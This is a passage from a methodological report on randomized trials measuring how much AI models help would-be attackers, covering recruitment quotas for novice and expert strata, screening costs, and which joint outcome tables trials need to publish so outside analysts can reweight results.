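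This is four times the variance of the overall uplift. A trial that estimates the overall uplift with 150 people would need 600 to estimate the difference as precisely.

Researchers may need more than that to detect a difference in effect between groups, because such differences are often smaller than the effects. If about half of the participants succeed, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly 1,900 people for an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point difference, the gap between RAND's estimates for novices and technical participants. With 80% of participants in one group, it needs about 2,900. Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with practitioners had more than 1,000 participants.

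Estimating average uplift under one attacker model doesn't require a precise estimate of the difference between groups. That precision matters when researchers want to know how the answer changes with the mix of attackers, or when they will make separate decisions about each group. The best quotas depend on which of these purposes the trial serves. The table again divides 150 people, assuming that 80% of attackers are novices and that success rates are near 50%.

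| Purpose | Novices | Technical participants | Standard error of attackers' average (points) | Standard error of the difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers' average uplift | 120 | 30 | 8.2 | 20.4 |
| Separate decisions for each group | 107 | 43 | 8.3 | 18.1 |
| Accurate uplift within each group | 100 | 50 | 8.5 | 17.3 |
| Difference between the groups | 75 | 75 | 9.5 | 16.3 |

The second row follows Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax-Regret Sample Selection in Randomized Experiments*, who minimize the largest expected loss from a wrong decision. They find that group sizes should be proportional to population shares raised to the power of two thirds when each group can get its own decision, but should match the population when one decision must apply to everyone. A developer who releases one model to all users is making a single decision, while one who can give verified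 professionals wider access is making separate decisions. The third row uses a rule from Dang and colleagues, who weight the squared error in each group's effect by the group's share. Their group sizes are proportional to the square root of that share, multiplied by a measure of variability.

The compromises in the middle rows add little to the standard error of the average. Moving 20 places from novices to technical participants, for example, raises it by 0.3 points and lowers the standard error of the difference by 3 points. No choice of quotas gets the standard error of the difference below 16 points, so going lower would require a larger trial.

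### Recruiting for several attacker models

If two attacker models are plausible, the organizers can choose quotas that work tolerably for both. Suppose one model has 90% novices and the other has 40%, and the trial again has 150 participants and success rates near 50%.

| Quotas | Standard error if 90% are novices (points) | Standard error if 40% are novices (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 135 novices, 15 technical | 8.2 | 15.9 |
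| 60 novices, 90 technical | 11.7 | 8.2 |
| 98 novices, 52 technical | 9.2 | 9.2 |

The last row gives up one point of precision under whichever model is right and avoids a much larger loss under the other.

When the organizers know nothing about the mix, the worst case is that all attackers belong to the stratum with the least precise estimate. The safest quotas therefore make every stratum's estimate equally precise, with sizes proportional to σₖ². If outcomes vary equally in every stratum, the strata are equal in size. Dang and colleagues reach a rule of the same form for their own measure of error. In one of their scenarios, quotas built around a best guess had up to 14% more error than planned when the guess was wrong. Quotas set without assuming anything about the mix had 2% more error than was planned for the best-guess quotas, whatever the mix turned out to be.

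Each stratum also needs a minimum number of people. The designs in *Balancing Covariates in Survey Experiments* (2026) put at least two people from each stratum in each arm. But with two people, a success rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so a useful minimum is much higher. The minimum should depend on the largest share of attackers that any plausible model assigns to the stratum. With ten people in each arm and success rates near 50%, a stratum's uplift has a standard error of about 22 points. If the stratum is 5% of attackers, that error adds little to the uncertainty of the average uplift. If it is 30%, the stratum alone gives the average a standard error of nearly 7 points.

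### How recent trials chose their participants

Aguirre and colleagues wanted to study lower-skilled attackers, so their skill tiers do not include expert hackers. Some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity. RAND's summary of the trial reports results for the tiers, but not how the team recruited people or tested their skill. An analyst would need those details to decide who counts as a novice in a matching attacker model.

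Zhang and colleagues recruited two groups and classified everyone as a biology novice based on self-reported backgrounds. One group did the written and multiple-choice problems, and most of its members were in-person staff paid $28 an hour, with no bonus for good results. The other group had programming experience and earned $50 for the coding tasks. Some participants in both groups had experience evaluating language models or writing prompts, which novice attackers may lack.

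This mix doesn't work as a set of strata because the two groups did different tasks, so a difference in their uplift could come from the people or from the tasks. An analyst who wanted a population with more programmers couldn't simply give the programmers more weight, because none of them did most of the other group's problems. To compare the groups, the organizers would have had to give both at least some of the same tasks.

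*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, describes a trial with explicit limits on participants' expertise. In most subjects, participants needed at least one relevant college-level course but could not have completed a degree in the field. The organizers invited more than 7,000 people, and over 2,000 registered. They checked every registration by hand and ended up with 527 usable participants.

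They excluded people without any training because such people couldn't act on a model's advice, and experts because they could already plan an attack. They also argue that experts would inflate the measured effect. That is doubtful in a randomized comparison, because experts' existing ability raises results in both arms. If experts have little left to gain, including them would lower the average uplift. Putting experts in a separate stratum would keep their results apart from the novices' and let an analyst include them when the modeled attackers include experts.

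### What limits recruitment

Specialists cost more than students. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, an advertisement for a study of expert hackers, offers $2,000 for about ten hours, which is four times the hourly rate that Zhang and colleagues paid programmers. Cytrynbaum shows that under a fixed budget, the best sampling rate falls with the square root of the cost per person. If specialists cost four times as much as other participants, their sampling rate relative to the others should therefore be half what the earlier formula suggests. For example, if specialists are 20% of attackers, a budget that covers 30 specialists and 120 other people would be better spent on 20 specialists and 160 others. With success rates near 50%, this would reduce the standard error of the estimated uplift from 8.2 to 7.7 points.

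Long trials make the problem worse, since few working professionals are free for four hours every weekday for eight weeks. At Trinity's rate, 30 specialists in a trial as long as Hong and colleagues' would cost about $940,000. One of that trial's researchers, writing for METR, says it cost $1.9 million in total and that four people worked on it for more than a year. He considers staff a greater obstacle than money. He also says most of the costs are fixed, so a trial four times as large might cost much less than four times as much.

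Organizers also have to check that people belong in the stratum they claim. *Efficiency and Equity in Screening for Participants in Representative Cybersecurity Studies* (2026) describes a hacking experiment that screened 269 candidates to find 61 qualified participants. According to the paper, self-reports can be unreliable and thorough skills tests take a lot of resources. Holders of a professional hacking certificate got further in the experiment than other participants, so the certificate was a useful shortcut for screening. Scores on a skills test correlated only moderately with progress (0.34), but such a test can find capable people who have no certificate.

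Ethics review limits what participants may learn. An independent review board approved the laboratory trial, and an advisory board with experts in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the risks of publishing it. Participants practiced separate steps without combining them into a complete project, which made the trial safer but less realistic. Stratified recruitment can increase the risk, because the formula may require organizers to recruit more people who are already close to success, for whom a few weeks of practice could also matter most. Organizers may reasonably turn away applicants who seem dangerous, even though this makes the volunteers less like attackers.

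No legitimate trial can fill a quota of people who intend to cause harm. The Amazon and Nemesys trial gave participants a profile of an imaginary attacker, including a life story and motives, to help them plan from that person's point of view. Role-play may change how people plan, but it is unlikely to make a volunteer persist for months or fear arrest.

Organizers can recruit for some of the traits that correlate with intent. In the earlier example, unmeasured persistence could move the estimate by about 5 points in either direction. If the organizers tested persistence before the trial and set quotas for it within each skill level, the analyst could weight for it instead of guessing its effect. This would double the number of strata, so it makes sense only for a trait that probably changes uplift a lot. A bias function would still have to cover traits that no screening test can measure,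 such as how someone works when a mistake could mean prison.

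## What must a trial publish so that others can reweight it?

Outside analysts can benefit from a trial's careful recruitment only if the team that ran it publishes how results differed between kinds of participants. Papers usually describe participants one characteristic at a time, with one table for education, another for experience and so on. These tables show whether the arms were balanced, but an outside analyst usually needs more to reweight the result.

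### Why separate tables are not enough

Suppose two trials each have 400 volunteers, and half the volunteers in every group have AI access. An analyst wants to reweight both trials' results to the same modeled population of attackers. All numbers here are invented.

| | Share of attackers | Volunteers in trial A | Uplift in trial A (points) | Volunteers in trial B | Uplift in trial B (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
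| Degree and experience | 10% | 100 | 25 | 160 | 17.5 |
| Degree only | 40% | 100 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Experience only | 40% | 100 | 15 | 40 | 30 |
| Neither | 10% | 100 | 5 | 160 | 5 |

In both trials, half of the volunteers have a degree and half have experience. Uplift averages 15 points overall. It is 20 points for people with a degree and 10 for people without one, and the figures are the same for people with and without experience. If the teams published only these separate summaries, nobody could tell the trials apart. Half of the attackers also have a degree and half have experience, so an analyst who matched those shares would leave every weight at 1 and report 15 points for each trial.

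A joint table, which covers every combination of characteristics, gives different answers:

trial A: 0.1 × 25 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.4 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 15 points

trial B: 0.1 × 17.5 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.1 × 5 = 26.25 points

In trial B, AI access helps most when someone has either a degree or experience but not both. Such people are 80% of the attackers but only 20% of the volunteers, so the separate summaries mostly reflect everyone else. The separate shares would be enough if the analyst assumed that the effects of a degree and of experience add up. That assumption holds in trial A but not in trial B, and the analyst can't tell this from the separate summaries.

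### Four levels of disclosure

A team can release its results in several ways. The table lists them from least to most revealing.

| What the team releases | What an outside analyst can do | What the analyst still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes by arm in each joint cell | Reweight to any mix of those cells | Add characteristics or redraw the cells |
| Weighted results for attacker models that analysts submit | Use characteristics too detailed for a public table | Check the calculation or explore the data |
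| Anonymized individual records | Choose the covariates, cells and statistical method | Use details that the team removed to protect participants |
| Full records under controlled access | Recode outcomes and study the raw material | Show readers the underlying data |

For a task that people pass or fail, the joint table needs only the number of participants and the number of successes in each cell and arm. From these counts, an analyst can calculate the attackers' uplift, its confidence interval and the effective sample size. The counts also give the success rate without AI, which the analyst needs to measure uplift on other scales, such as the odds ratio. If the trial recorded partial progress, the table should give the number of people who reached each step, because averages would hide the spread of outcomes. An agency can apply a secret attacker model to a published joint table without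 revealing the model.

A joint table is less useful when the outcome is rare. A table with four yes-or-no characteristics and two arms has 32 rows. Only nine people completed the core tasks in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, so at least 23 rows would contain no successes.

If the team instead runs the calculation for attacker models that others submit, it can use exact ages or years of experience without publishing them. But someone who submits a model with all attackers in one cell learns that cell's uplift, because the result is a weighted sum of cell uplifts. Two slightly different models can reveal nearly as much. If raising the novice share from 50% to 51% raises the result by 0.13 points, novices must gain 13 points more than technical people. The team can prevent this by rounding results, limiting the number of requests, and refusing models that leave either arm with a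 very small effective sample size. It should return the standard error, the largest weight and each arm's effective sample size along with the estimate.

Individual records have one row per participant, with the arm, the covariates and the outcomes. An analyst can use them to fit an outcome model, balance averages or resample participants, and to decide where to divide novices from experienced people. The analyst can also see which tasks each person completed, which isn't possible from separate success rates for each task.

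Under controlled access, approved researchers sign an agreement and work with the full records on a secure system, and staff check the results before they leave it. These records can include chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. Rodriguez and colleagues needed the notebooks to correct errors in how material requests were coded, which would have remained if they had used only a table of outcomes.

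### What published trials allow

Hong and colleagues report the age, sex, ethnicity, education, field of study and biology experience of participants in each arm, along with their attitudes to AI, confidence and perfectionism. But each characteristic has its own table, and none of these tables includes outcomes, so an outside analyst can calculate only a range of possible results for the main outcome, as in the undergraduate example.

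For the cell culture task, the published subgroup tests allow an approximate reweighting by one characteristic at a time. Each additional standard deviation of biology experience multiplied the odds of success by 1.21 in the control arm and by 0.82 in the AI arm. An analyst can combine these ratios with the overall success rates of 55.3% and 68.8%, treating those as the rates for someone with average experience:

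| Biology experience (0–30 scale) | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0 (one standard deviation below average) | 50.5% | 72.9% | 22 |
| About 9 (one standard deviation above average) | 60.0% | 64.4% | 4 |

If 20% of attackers resembled the people in the top row and 80% resembled those in the bottom row (invented shares), their average uplift would be about 8 points, compared with 13.6 in the trial. By a rough calculation, the 95% interval would run from −10 to 26 points. The confidence intervals for both odds ratios include 1, so the apparent trend may be due to chance.

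An analyst can't reweight by two characteristics at once. The tests also cover earlier experience with AI, but the paper doesn't report how often people with more biology experience also had more AI experience, or fit a model that includes both. The researchers tested nonverbal reasoning at the end of the study, and only 127 of the 153 participants took the test, so weights based on those scores would leave out the other 26.

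Even a share that the paper reports separately can be uncertain. The paper's text describes 18% of participants as being from the humanities or other disciplines, but its education table lists only ten people (6.5%) outside science and technology, plus nine whose field is missing. If half of the modeled attackers came from these other fields (an invented share), each participant from them would have a weight of 2.8 using the text's figure and 7.7 using the table's. The text and table may classify fields differently, and individual records with a codebook would settle the question.

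The paper's data statement lists the preregistration and analysis plan, but not participant records. The analysis code is public, so an outsider could add a reweighting step and ask the team to run it, which would be the second level of disclosure.

RAND's public summary of the trial by Aguirre and colleagues gives the total number of participants, the even split between arms, and the uplift for each skill tier on the easiest attack chain. That is enough to calculate a point estimate for any mix of the two tiers, but not its uncertainty, because the summary doesn't give the number of participants in each tier. Suppose 80% of attackers are technical and about half of the participants succeed. The standard error would be about 9 percentage points if the tiers were equal in size, but about 13 if the trial had 120 novices and 37 technical participants.

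The summary also omits the success rates behind the two uplifts. An 18-point gain could be a rise from 2% to 20% or from 60% to 78%, and these have very different implications for attackers with a different baseline success rate. The summary doesn't separate technical participants with a cybersecurity background from the rest, although a modeled attacker population might include many more of them. It also doesn't separate the effects of the several AI models used, which ranged from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to GPT-5. An analyst would need outcomes by tier, background and arm, either from the full report or from the researchers.

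AI developers often report uplift studies in model cards or system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. One practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues found it very hard to tell from these cards, for example, whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a long planning exercise. Paskov and colleagues cite Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 as an example of results published without important details of the method for safety reasons.

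An analyst cannot reweight a trial's results from a card that gives only the average score in each arm. Even with the complete records of Reflection's trial, an analyst could reweight only the difference between its two models.

### What reporting guidelines recommend

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* covers most of what an outside analyst needs. It recommends that researchers measure expertise and familiarity with AI before randomization, and that they compare each arm, not just the whole sample, with the target population. It also recommends that they choose the likely effect modifiers in advance, report tests of them, and state when readers should not apply the findings elsewhere.

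For combining studies, the guidelines list means, standard deviations, group sizes and exact p-values, along with subgroup analyses. Trials A and B show that a team could report all of these for each characteristic separately and still leave the joint cells unknown. But the guidelines also call for anonymized individual records in a public repository, with a codebook and the complete analysis code. An analyst could build any joint table from those records.

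The guidelines grade openness in four levels, which differ from the levels of disclosure above. At the first level, researchers disclose whether they followed practices such as preregistration and data sharing. At the second, they share the materials. At the third, an independent party verifies that the materials are complete and that the code produces the reported results. At the fourth, other researchers repeat the analysis, try reasonable alternatives, or run a new study. The paper cites evidence from the social and behavioral sciences that 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numerical estimate. Reweighting adds choices, such as how to define the cells and whether to cap the weights, so readers have good reason to want the data as well as the final figure.

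The paper acknowledges that nobody has tested whether following its guidelines improves research, and that smaller teams may struggle to meet them all. A joint table is easier to provide, since a team with clean data can produce one quickly.

The main reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations is STREAM. According to the same paper, it focuses on benchmarks, which test a model's own answers, and explicitly excludes randomized trials that compare people with and without AI. A developer could therefore follow STREAM in full and still publish an uplift trial that nobody else can reweight.

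### Reasons for withholding data

Teams may worry that readers could identify participants in small cells. The control arm in the laboratory trial had three people with bachelor's degrees and four with master's degrees. If the published results showed that all four people with master's degrees had failed, a reader who knew one of them had been in that arm would learn that person's result. Removing names from individual records doesn't solve this. The average age in the control arm was 24, with a standard deviation of 11.5 years, and nobody was under 18, so a few participants must have been much older than the rest and would be easy to recognize by their age.

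A common safeguard is to hide any cell with fewer than five people. Here it would hide both groups of graduates in the control arm, although graduates might represent most of the attackers. Merging the two groups would give a cell of seven, but anyone reweighting the results would then have to assume that both groups gain equally from AI. The team could instead keep the small cells private and run attacker models that others submit, or give approved researchers access to the records. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends letting participants consent separately to different uses of their data. Organizers have to ask for this consent before the trial because they may not be able to reach everyone afterward.

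The data could also help attackers. That is a strong reason to restrict chat transcripts, which may contain working instructions or ways around a model's refusals. A table showing how many people with a given background succeeded is much safer to publish, because it contains no procedure and the team can label the task's steps by number. The table might reveal which kinds of people gain most from AI, but published averages by skill tier already do that to some extent.

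For harder cases, a practitioner interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommended that advisory boards of scientific and security experts decide what is safe to release. Paskov and colleagues also describe tiered access, in which the public gets enough information to interpret the result and selected researchers see the sensitive details. A board like the one used in the laboratory trial could review a joint table.

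Commercial secrecy is harder to overcome, because a company may have no interest in letting others recalculate its results. Interviewees did not expect three of the 16 studies to be published at all, for proprietary or security reasons. Another interviewee suggested writing publication rights into the contract, but Paskov and colleagues caution that researchers who depend on a developer for access may have little power to negotiate. But industry involvement doesn't rule out publication. Hong and colleagues published their trial, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped to fund and advised through a representative on the trial's advisory board.

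A joint table shows how people performed with a model without disclosing how the company built it. If a company won't publish the table, it can give the records to an independent body that runs attacker models submitted by others and releases only the weighted results. The company shouldn't run these models alone, since it could decline requests that might produce unwelcome results. Aguirre and colleagues recommend that policymakers require developers to report the potential uplift from their models. That rule would be much more useful if it also required developers to publish outcomes by joint cell or have an independent body calculate weighted results from them.
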